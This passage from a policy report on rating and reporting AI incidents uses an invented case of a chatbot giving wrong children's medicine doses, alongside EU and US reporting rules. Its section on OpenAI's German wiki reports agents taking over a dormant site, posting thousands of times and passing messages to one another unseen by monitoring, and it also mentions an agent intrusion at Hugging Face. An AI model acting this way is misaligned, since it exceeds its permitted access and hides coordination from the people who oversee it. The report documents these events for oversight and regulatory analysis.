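The Grok case shows why the pattern criterion is useful, since thousands of uncoordinated users made the images and few images would have justified an international response on their own. The ricin case shows the risk of waiting for confirmation that AI played a part. It led to no action partly because nobody had confirmed this, and such confirmation is normally missing in the first hours of an incident.

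The flowchart's designers tested it on ten cases that they chose and judged themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to find out when the outcome would change. The ten cases can reveal unclear criteria but not how often the flowchart gives the right answer.

Gomez and colleagues found that existing severity scales lacked adequate categories for manipulation and psychological harm, a gap that the MIT tracker's new categories partly fill. None of the scales they examined adjusts the rating when the victims are children or otherwise vulnerable. For wrong doses of medicine, such an adjustment might count the same danger twice, because small children are more likely to be badly injured by an overdose and a count of severe injuries would already reflect that. The argument for an adjustment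 is stronger where the injury is harder to count, as when a chatbot encourages the delusions of someone with psychosis.

The framework's most original part is its treatment of irreversible harm. Assessors ask in turn whether anyone can stop the harmful process, regain control of the system, restore its technical state and restore the state of society, including trust in institutions. For each step, they estimate a number *D* between 0 (fully reversible) and 1 (irreversible). If nobody can regain control, *D* is also 1 for the last two steps. In the invented incident, the first three values would be close to 0, because the provider can bring back the old model. But a child's permanent injury doesn't clearly belong to any of the four steps, so assessors would have to count it in the severity rating.

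### Classifying the trend

Mengesha and colleagues classify how a kind of harm changes between two periods, but do not rate how severe each incident is. They estimate exposure, the number of opportunities for harm, separately from the harm itself. They then assign a category based on both exposure and harm per exposure.

| | Harm per exposure is rising | Harm per exposure is falling |
|---|---|---|
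| Exposure is rising | Escalating: urgent attention | Mitigating: close monitoring |
| Exposure is falling | Concentrating: targeted protection | Receding: continue as before |

For example, if twice as many parents ask a chatbot about medicine and the number of overdoses rises by half, the harm per question has fallen by a quarter, so the category would be "mitigating".

They also let the analyst decline to assign a level. When the plausible range for either quantity spans more than two orders of magnitude, such as 50 to 10,000 injuries, the result is "unclassifiable". Mengesha and colleagues treat this as a finding, and it is more useful than a guessed level.

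The method was designed to compare years, and it gives an odd result for the invented incident. The update raised the rate of wrong doses from 0.05% to 0.25% of conversations, while traffic presumably stayed about the same from week to week. Under the basic rules, rising harm with flat exposure is "escalating". But the version that includes uncertainty treats a change of less than about 5% as flat, and labels every case with a flat trend "unclassifiable". A fivefold increase in wrong doses would therefore be unclassifiable because traffic hadn't changed. A provider adapting the method to a single incident would need to remove that rule.

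### Rating the invented incident

The estimates of how many people gave a wrong dose ranged from about 500 to 5,000, with a middle estimate of 2,500. Whether the severity level depends on which estimate is right depends on how much harm the wrong doses caused. Suppose that each wrong dose goes to a different child, and that one in 100 of these children needs hospital treatment for a serious injury and one in 5,000 dies. Both rates are invented.

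| | 500 wrong doses | 2,500 wrong doses | 5,000 wrong doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected hospital patients | 5 | 25 | 50 |
| Chance of at least one death | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| OECD tier | Serious incident | Serious incident | Serious incident |
| MIT level for physical harm if no child dies | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Most likely MIT level for physical harm | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The OECD tier is the same in all three columns because a single seriously injured child is enough for a serious incident, and 50 patients spread over many hospitals would not exceed society's capacity to cope.

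The MIT level changes only if a child dies. With these shares, a death becomes more likely than not at about 3,500 wrong doses. Level 4 requires 100 deaths, which is one for every 50 children even at the highest estimate. If each hospital stay costs $5,000, the total ranges from $25,000 to $250,000, so the financial level stays at 2.

A tenfold uncertainty in the number of people affected may not matter when rating an incident early. In that case, more work on the count would do little to improve the rating, and calling hospitals to ask whether any child has died or is in danger would help much more.

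However, the low sensitivity means that neither scale distinguishes between five hospital patients and 50, who need very different amounts of help. An authority can use a level to recognize that an incident needs attention, but it still needs the estimated number of people harmed and the range of that estimate before it can send help.

The incident could get almost any rating in the tracker's older view by number of people, depending on what is counted. Counting everyone exposed would put it above the 1 million cut-off. Counting wrong doses would put it below 1,000 in the first column and above 1,000 in the other two. Counting hospital patients would put it below 1,000 in all three.

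The incident meets none of the escalation framework's immediate triggers. Gomez and colleagues give a severity of 4 as an example of what warrants escalation in any sector. If that corresponds to level 4 on the MIT scale, the incident wouldn't be severe enough to qualify. It might still have harmed children in several countries, but the provider can stop it by withdrawing the update, so an alert seems the most likely outcome at all three sizes.

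### Why levels can't be added or averaged

Severity levels are *ordinal*, meaning they have an order but no fixed distances between them. Level 4 is worse than level 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose two kinds of AI system have each had 100 incidents. The first kind had 90 at level 1 and 10 at level 5, and the second had 60 at level 1 and 40 at level 2. The average level is 1.4 for both, even though on the MIT scale the first has caused ten catastrophes, each of which may have killed more than a million people, and the second has killed nobody.

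Numbering the levels 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 instead changes the averages to about 1,001 and 4.6. The comparison therefore depends on how far apart the analyst sets the levels.

Two recent papers try to solve this problem. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) argue that annotators may agree that bodily harm is worse than a financial loss without agreeing on how much worse. They propose a measure, AIH, that is meant to use only the order of severity. For each level *k* out of *m*, they plot the share of incidents at or below that level on the horizontal axis and *k/m* on the vertical axis. AIH is the area under the curve.

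With straight lines between the points, each level contributes its share of incidents, *fₖ*, multiplied by the average height of its segment:

**AIH = Σ fₖ × (k − ½) / m = (average level − ½) / m**

So AIH is the average level on a different scale. Spacing the levels evenly on the vertical axis reintroduces the equal distances the method was meant to avoid. The two systems above, with average levels of 1.4, would both have an AIH of 0.18. Consistent with this, Vei and colleagues report that AIH and an older index based on average rank are linear transformations of each other.

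Their main test also used unusual levels. Using 816 expert annotations of AI incidents, they ranked groups of people, such as users and vulnerable groups, by how severe harm to each group would be. A category of harm got a high score if it often affected highly ranked groups, regardless of how badly each person was hurt.

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) applies related methods to 1,498 incidents from the MIT tracker. Each incident has three ratings for each kind of harm: direct, indirect and inferred from the description. Economists use a *Lorenz curve* to graph how unequally income is distributed, and the *Gini index* condenses the curve into one number. A *Lorenz zonoid* extends the curve to several dimensions, so the analysis can keep the three ratings separate.

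The two methods produce nearly opposite rankings. For direct harm, malicious content has the highest AIH of the ten kinds (0.359) and environmental harm the lowest (0.250). On the multidimensional Gini index, environmental harm has the highest value (0.461) and malicious content the lowest (0.359).

The Gini index measures how unevenly incidents are spread across the levels. Almost every incident has the lowest rating for environmental harm, which is a very uneven spread. If all the incidents were at level 1 on all three ratings, the formula would give 0.462, almost exactly the value for environmental harm. It would also give 0.462 if they were all at level 5, because the index doesn't depend on the order of the levels.

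Giudici and colleagues warn that a higher value doesn't by itself mean greater severity, more victims or more importance to society. But they suggest that the top categories may deserve closer examination when governments or companies set priorities. The values don't justify that suggestion, since a category can rank first because it has had almost no serious incidents.

An analyst can avoid this problem with a simpler summary, the share of incidents at or above each level. If that share is larger for one system than for another at every level, that system has the worse record, however far apart the levels are. The two systems above don't meet this condition, because 10% of the first system's incidents and 40% of the second's are at level 2 or higher, but only the first has any at level 5. Choosing between them requires a judgement about how many injuries are as bad as a catastrophe, which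 an index can't provide.

The same difficulty arises within a single incident that causes several kinds of harm. MIT FutureTech told the experts in its survey to use the highest level among them. That rule works only if the same level represents equal severity in every column, which Mylius explicitly doesn't claim. Under the rule, a leak of 1.1 million people's data (level 4) would be rated as more severe than a fault that kills 99 children (level 3). Publishing the level for each kind of harm avoids this problem and takes one more line.

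### Disagreement between raters

Two people who apply the same criteria may choose different levels. Mylius estimated from spot checks that the tracker's language model differed from a human rater by one or two levels in about 20% of incidents, most often for kinds of harm with no numerical criteria. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now reports that the tool agrees with a consensus of experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. That comparison has limited value unless readers know how well the experts agree, and the supporting article has not yet been published. The Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* puts the number of rated incidents at 1,600 and states that a systematic validation study is not yet complete.

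Small error rates distort the counts most at the top of the scale, where there are few incidents. Suppose that 100 incidents belong at level 3 and 10 at level 4. If raters mistakenly rate a tenth of the level 3 incidents as level 4 and rate all the level 4 incidents correctly, half of the 20 incidents listed at level 4 don't belong there.

Vague wording causes some of the disagreement. In an older scale that the AI Incident Database displays, harm is "severe" when a small number of people "were or were almost gravely injured or killed". One rater might count every child who got a tenfold overdose as almost killed, while another might count only those who reached intensive care. The level also covers both actual and near harm, so a "severe" rating doesn't show which occurred.

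In the invented incident, two people could rate the same evidence independently before discussing it. If they disagree, it will usually be because a fact is missing, such as whether a child in hospital took the dose the chatbot suggested.

### Thresholds that reward a low count

A fixed threshold gives a provider a reason to keep an incident's rating below it. On the MIT scale, one death can move an incident from level 2 to level 3, so the provider might insist that nobody has proved the model caused the death. That may well be true, since proof often takes months. But if only proven deaths counted, the incident would stay at level 2 for as long as the provider could prolong the argument.

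Thresholds can also affect whether a provider keeps looking for cases. If 1,000 wrong doses would trigger a higher level, a provider with 950 confirmed cases has little incentive to search its remaining conversations. It is safer to base the rating on the estimated total, including cases nobody has found yet, and to have someone outside the company check it against the data.

A continuous scale like Smythe's has no thresholds to stay below. The logarithm of the number of wrong doses is 2.7 for 500, 3.4 for 2,500 and 3.7 for 5,000, so leaving out a few cases would hardly change it. But somebody would still have to set a threshold for alerting the chief executive.

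### Mild harm to millions

A scale based on the worst injury gives little weight to how many people are harmed. On the MIT scale for physical harm, a faulty answer that made 2 million people nauseous for a day and did nothing else would be level 1, while a fault that killed one person would be level 3.

Health economists compare such cases using *disability-adjusted life years*, which add the years lost to early death to the years lived in poor health, multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1. With an invented weight of 0.07 for nausea, the calculation is

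**2,000,000 people × 1/365 year × 0.07 ≈ 384 years**

If a small child who dies loses about 80 years, this equals nearly five deaths. With a weight of 0.01, the total falls to 55 years, which is less than one death. Most people would probably struggle to say which weight is right, and some would reject the idea that any amount of nausea can equal a child's death.

Gomez and colleagues describe these weights as the closest existing analogue to their own measure of irreversible harm. They also acknowledge that putting deaths, distress and political manipulation on one scale requires value judgements, and that such scales tend to favour harm that is easy to count. During an incident, a provider rarely needs to decide how much one harm counts against another. One child in danger needs doctors and a personal warning, while 2 million nauseous people need a notice and a corrected answer, and the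 provider can do both at once.

### Ratings made during an incident

Few of these systems have rules for an incident that is still under way. The OECD's tiers have none. The MIT tracker works from published reports, and the UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre issues its categories weeks after an attack. INES has provisional ratings, but Fukushima showed that a provisional rating based on what has been confirmed can be far too low.

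Two of the AI proposals treat weak evidence in opposite ways. Singh's *Dominant-Harm-Anchored Severity Scoring Engine for AI Incident Classification* describes a system that can lower a score, but never raise it, if the evidence is poor, the cause is uncertain or the investigation is still open. The system also requires a person to review the result when confidence is low. In the framework from Gomez and colleagues, if the consequences are uncertain and the harm may be irreversible, assessors give the incident a provisional high severity until they can rule out irreversible harm.

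Singh's rule suits a database, where an unproven accusation should count for less than an established fact. It would be dangerous in the first 48 hours of an incident, because the evidence is always poor and the investigation still open, so every incident would start with a reduced score.

The provisional high rating follows from the economic concept of *quasi-option value*. Waiting for better information is valuable only if it leaves the choice open. A provider can restore an update the day after withdrawing it unnecessarily, but can't undo a death caused by leaving it running. However, almost any fault in medical advice could start with a high rating under this rule, so it needs a limit, such as requiring a specific way the fault could cause irreversible harm and at least one confirmed example of the fault.

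The invented incident meets this condition. Pharmacists have confirmed wrong doses, and up to 900 conversations in the provider's own apps could contain a tenfold overdose, even though the sample contained none. The provider should therefore act as if the incident were level 3, while recording that the confirmed harm is still at a lower level. A day without new complaints would not be enough to drop the higher rating, but the provider could do so after it has withdrawn the update, searched the readable conversations for tenfold overdoses, heard from its riskiest customers and asked hospitals about children who became ill after the last likely dose.

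## What must be reported, how soon, and how to state an uncertain figure

A company's legal duties during an incident depend on definitions and deadlines that lawmakers have set, however the company itself rates the incident. In July 2025, only China and the European Union required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. California and New York have since passed laws of their own.

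### Who has to report, and when

The table compares four sets of rules for AI with two older EU laws, the GDPR and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at financial firms. The row on Article 73 of the EU's AI Act uses the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The voluntary *code of practice* describes how providers of the most capable general-purpose models can comply with the Act.

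| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline for the first report | Number of people required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to the national market surveillance authority or the EU's AI Office | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | No |
| EU code of practice | Providers that signed it, to the AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | 15 days for serious harm to health, rights or property; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | No, only the harm and the affected group |
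| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, from January 1, 2027 | No |
| GDPR | The organisation responsible for the personal data, to the data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | Yes, approximately and where possible |
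| DORA | Financial firms, to their supervisor | 4 hours after classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware | Yes, in the second report |

None of the four AI rules requires a headcount. The GDPR and DORA do, but both accept an estimate. Under the GDPR, an organisation can send the details in phases. Under DORA, an incident passes one of several thresholds if it affects more than 100,000 clients or more than 10% of those using the service. A firm that cannot count the affected clients must estimate the number from comparable periods, and the reporting form has a field for whether the figure is actual or estimated. An AI reporting form could easily include the same field.

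Article 55 of the AI Act separately covers models with *systemic risk*, the EU's term for the most capable general-purpose models. Their providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Article 55 sets no limit in days. Fortune (2026) attributed limits of 15 and two days to it, but those come from Article 73 and the code.

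The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers four outcomes: a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The harm must have happened, so what the OECD calls a hazard doesn't qualify. DLA Piper adds that industry has criticised many of the definition's terms as vague.

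California's definition is narrower still. It covers injuries from stolen models or loss of control, some kinds of deception by a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through means such as weapons or cyberattacks. A wrong dose of fever syrup would not be covered, regardless of how many children took it, and it isn't a breach of personal data under the GDPR either.

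In the invented incident, Article 55 and the code are therefore the most likely to apply, if the model is capable enough and the provider has signed the code. But after 48 hours the provider has 44 complaints and may not know of any seriously ill child. If it doesn't, no deadline has started. Even after one starts, the provider has much more time to report than to make the four decisions. If the update stayed live for 15 days, the model would give about 187,500 wrong answers before the report was due.

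### When Article 73 starts to apply

Many web pages still give August 2, 2026 as the date Article 73 takes effect. They include a widely used copy of the law, EU AI Act's *Article 73*, and the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The Digital Omnibus, the July 2026 amendment, made that date misleading without changing it directly.

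The amendment postponed three sections of the Act, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the main duties for such systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for those in regulated products, such as medical devices.

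Article 73 is in a different chapter, so read literally, it has applied since August 2026. However, it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, therefore gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for the reporting duty itself, which seems the right practical reading. Systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly, so some will stay outside the rules for longer.

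The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2, 2025. It published a draft that September, and Latvijas Banka still listed it as a draft in August 2026. One aim of the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is an early warning system that reveals harmful patterns. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the draft also counts indirect causes, as when an AI system analyses a patient's data wrongly and harm follows after a doctor acts on the result. By the same reasoning, the father's decision to give the syrup would not break the link between the model's answer and his daughter's illness.

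The pharmacy's chat may not fall under Article 73, though. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes sorting emergency patients and deciding who is eligible for health care, but not ordinary advice about medicines. If the chat counts as a medical device, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, and the separate law on medical devices governs reports of injuries.

Where Article 73 applies, the deadline can start when a customer becomes aware of the incident, so the provider's 15 days may run out while a complaint sits unread at the pharmacy. Before it informs the authorities, the provider must also not investigate in ways that alter the system and could hinder a later search for the cause. It can still withdraw the update, but it should keep an unchanged copy, which it also needs for replaying questions.

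### OpenAI's report on the German wiki

In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki. They wrote about 18,000 posts there over two months and used the site to pass messages to one another. OpenAI acknowledged the incident on September 5, after a news investigation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

Two days later, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report. His confirmation is the strongest public evidence of the filing. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* quotes him as saying that such reports "are not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the planned measures. He would not say when the report arrived. The date matters because reports are due "without undue delay", and Reuters had reported that OpenAI's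 leadership knew about the wiki for weeks before saying anything publicly.

It is unclear whether OpenAI had to file a serious incident report. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the agents stole nothing. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the code has deadlines for security breaches and for serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' posts fits neither well. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) compares the facts with the Act's definition and reaches a similar conclusion. Hennis works for a company that sells compliance training, but anyone can check his comparison against the definition, and it seems right on the published facts.

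Hennis also notes that the code mentions near misses three times, although the Act never does. A provider that has signed the code must consider them when it reassesses its risks, even if it doesn't have to report them. Thousands of wrong doses with no confirmed illness would be a near miss.

A second gap in the law is that, according to TNW, the duties in Article 55 begin only when a provider places a model on the market. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was an internal one it had never released. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, report that the agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been released. OpenAI informed the AI Office of the intrusion. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, conclude that it was reportable but that future incidents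 may not be. The gap would not help the provider in the invented incident, because its faulty update was available to everyone.

OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. The number of reports is a poor measure of the number of incidents, since OpenAI reported an event that caused no known harm but did not formally report RubyGems.

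Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described a Commission investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic in October, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported that the Commission sent both companies further questions in late November. For now, companies decide how, when and what to report (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*).

### What an authority can find out by itself

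Outside researchers discovered what was happening on the wiki, and neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office had caught it. A provider can't report a problem it hasn't noticed, so an authority needs its own sources.

Until August 2, 2026, the EU AI Office could only engage informally with providers of general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. It can now order providers to answer questions and hand over documents, and it can request access to their models and test them. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lawyer quoted by TNW notes that refusing a request or giving misleading answers can itself lead to a fine. In the first reported use of these powers, the Commission asked selected developers about security, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts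 With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

Such orders may be too slow for the first 48 hours. The unit that handles them had 36 people when the powers took effect, TNW reported. Under the old informal arrangements, the EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before getting it.

Responsibility would also be divided in the invented incident. The amended Act puts the AI Office in charge of most apps whose maker also developed the model, which would cover the 6 million conversations in the provider's own apps. National authorities would supervise most of the products made by its customers, such as the pharmacy's chat. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act on an app the Office supervises, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. A health ministry can use its own powers in the meantime.

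An authority's order during an incident should also request the number of conversations by hour, model version and topic; the size of any sample; and the classifier's error rates. For high-risk systems, the Act gives market surveillance authorities access to technical documentation and training data and, under certain conditions, source code. These could help explain the fault, but they don't show how many parents received a wrong dose.

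Authorities have better access than providers to evidence from outside the company. They can combine hospital records, calls to poison centres and complaints about several companies. In the invented incident, a health authority could learn of the rise from 200 expected calls to 300 before the provider noticed anything. But the calls alone would not identify the model.

Sampling from outside the provider can fill part of that gap. EU product law lets authorities obtain samples under a cover identity, and the AI Act allows them to use this power remotely. Suppose an official asks the provider's app 300 typical questions about children's medicine, and pharmacists find 14 of the answers wrong. The error rate is 4.7%, with a 95% range of about 2.8% to 7.7%.

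The official then needs only one number from the provider: how many conversations mentioned a child and a medicine. The answer is 300,000, so the estimate is

**300,000 × 4.7% ≈ 14,000 wrong answers**

with a range of about 8,400 to 23,000. That is close to the provider's own estimate of 15,000, and nobody has had to read a single parent's conversation. The method works only if the test questions resemble real ones and the provider's count is honest, but it would reveal a provider that was too low by a factor of ten.

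Finally, an authority could place evaluators inside the company, as US bank supervisors do at the largest banks. An evaluator who already has access to the logs and knows how they work could check the provider's figures on the first day of an incident. The evaluator would need to be free to pass on the results without the provider's approval. Evaluators who work in a company for years may come to share its view of its problems, so rotating them would help.

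### Writing an interim estimate

An *interim estimate* is a figure that the provider gives during the incident and expects to revise. It should state when it was made, what it counts, its range, how much traffic nobody has examined, the main assumption and when the next update will come. In the invented incident, the first public one could read:

> This is an interim estimate as of 09:00 UTC on day three, 48 hours after the update went live. The model gave a wrong dose of children's medicine in about 15,000 conversations in the company's own apps (likely range 10,000 to 20,000). The other 40% of the model's conversations came through business customers, and the company cannot read them. If the fault was equally common there, they contain about 10,000 more wrong answers, but the true number could be much higher. The number of children who took a wrong dose or became ill is not yet known. The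 company has withdrawn the update. Anyone who asked for a dose in the past two days should check it against the label or with a pharmacist before giving more. The next update will be at 21:00 UTC.

The time belongs in the same sentence as the figure, because reporters may repeat the figure days later, as happened with OpenAI's count of notified organisations. The unit belongs there too, because many readers would assume that "affected 15,000" meant 15,000 children. The notice leaves out the 10 million conversations because some headline writers would use the largest number available.

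The range covers only the part of the traffic that the provider has sampled. Extending it to 17,000 to 33,000 for all 10 million conversations would be falsely precise, because the pharmacy's high error rate could raise the total by thousands. It is more honest to state the assumption about the unseen 40% separately, so that a reader who knows something about those customers can replace it.

Managers sometimes worry that the public will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020 in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range reduced trust in the figure and its source only slightly. Vague wording, such as saying there was "some uncertainty", reduced trust more. These results support giving a range, although the experiments concerned subjects such as unemployment and migration, and a frightened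 parent might react differently.

An authority needs a longer version that adds the sample size, the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, the number of cases pharmacists have confirmed, and customers' answers so far. The provider should mark each figure as counted or estimated, as DORA's form does, and say what is missing. Article 73 explicitly allows an incomplete first report, and the fines for incomplete information apply mainly to answers to the Commission's own requests.

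With each new estimate, the provider should also explain why the figure has changed. Suppose the provider withdraws the model update at hour 48 and the pharmacy reports its 5,000 wrong answers that afternoon. The estimate for business customers rises from 10,000 to 14,750, and the total from 25,000 to 29,750. Without an explanation, readers would conclude that the fault was getting worse, when the model had stopped giving these answers and the estimate had risen only because the count was more complete. The provider should report a decrease as prominently as an increase, or people who notice it will suspect that the provider is hiding something.

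### The cost of waiting

While the update is live, studying it for longer has a cost that the provider can calculate:

**added wrong doses = wrong answers per hour × hours × acted-on share**

The model has given about 25,000 wrong answers in 48 hours, or about 520 an hour, so another 12 hours would add about 6,250. If parents act on 10% of those, they would give about 625 more wrong doses. At the invented rate of one serious injury per 100 wrong doses, about six more children would need hospital treatment.

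The old model also makes mistakes, at a fifth of the rate, so going back to it would not prevent all of this. Withdrawing the update 12 hours earlier would therefore prevent about 5,000 wrong answers and 500 wrong doses, and keep about five people out of hospital.

The provider would learn little from the delay. If it used the 12 hours to double its sample from 20,000 conversations to 40,000, the range for its own apps would narrow from 10,400–19,600 to about 11,700–18,300. The provider would make the same decision at any number in either range. The delay would also add about 3,750 wrong answers in those apps, far more than the roughly 1,300 by which each end of the range would move.

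Waiting makes more sense when the fault itself is in doubt. Suppose three complaints have arrived, no pharmacist has checked them, and the provider thinks there is a 10% chance that they are right. The expected harm from a 12-hour delay is then about 50 avoidable wrong doses, a tenth of what it would be if the fault were certain. Going back to the version everyone was using two days earlier will usually do less harm than that, unless the update fixed something dangerous, such as a security hole. A pharmacist might need only an hour to check the three complaints, and doing that first is better than either studying the problem for 12 hours or acting without any check.

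Delaying a warning can cause more harm, because parents may still act on answers they already have. If the medicine is due every six hours, a child whose father relies on the model's answer could take two more wrong doses during a 12-hour delay. The provider therefore should not postpone the warning just because the update is offline.

### False alarms, warning fatigue and lawsuits

Warning people early can also do harm. In October 1995, the UK's drug safety committee warned that certain contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots. The pills raised the risk from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000, but many women heard only that it had doubled and stopped taking the pill. Researchers later estimated that the scare led to about 13,000 more abortions in England and Wales the following year. The committee was right that the risk was higher, but much of the damage came from how the figure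 was communicated to the public.

A parent who reads that a chatbot gave wrong doses might similarly stop giving a child an antibiotic or asthma medicine. The notice should therefore tell parents to check the dose and not to stop a prescribed medicine without advice. Confidence may not return when the danger has passed. After the pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccinations, for example, far fewer adults were willing to take that vaccine.

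Repeated false alarms may make people ignore later warnings, though the evidence is mixed. In a 2009 study of US tornadoes, the economists Simmons and Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where false alarms were more common. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of false alarms raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. But in surveys of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States, published in 2019, people's impressions of how often warnings were false did not match the actual rate in their county. The researchers concluded that worries about complacency might be overblown.

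Withdrawing an update causes much less warning fatigue than notifying the public, because most users never notice the withdrawal. A provider can therefore withdraw a model on suspicion alone and save its broad notices for faults that pharmacists have confirmed. The notice to everyone who mentioned a child and a medicine would still be unnecessary for about 95% of recipients. If the provider sent such a notice every month, parents would probably stop opening them.

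Research on data breaches suggests that notices help somewhat and drive away few customers. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti estimated in 2011 that US state laws requiring such notices had reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%. In a 2016 survey by the research organisation RAND, 44% of people who had received a notice already knew about the breach from another source, and only 11% stopped dealing with the company afterwards. A prompt notice should be worth more in the invented incident, because a child may need the correct dose tonight, whereas a stolen password can still be changed weeks later.

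Legal exposure is a reason for caution about reporting, but staying silent also creates it. Under the EU's code, reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". That statement does not bind courts in other countries, where a family's lawyers could try to use the report. In US federal courts, lawyers cannot use a later safety measure, such as withdrawing a product, to prove that the company was negligent, although they may use it for other purposes.

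Concealing an incident can cost far more. In 2016, Uber learned that hackers had taken data on 57 million passengers and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and didn't tell the public or the people affected for about a year. In 2018 it agreed to pay $148 million to settle claims by every US state, and a jury later convicted its former security chief of obstructing an investigation.

Lawyers can reduce the risk without delaying the notice. They can check that it separates confirmed facts from estimates and does not claim that the model caused a particular child's illness before anyone has examined the case. They can do most of this before any incident by approving a template with blanks for the time, the count, the range and the next update. If the lawyers need 12 hours to review the wording while the update is live, the review adds about 625 wrong doses, and the provider may have to explain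 that delay in court.
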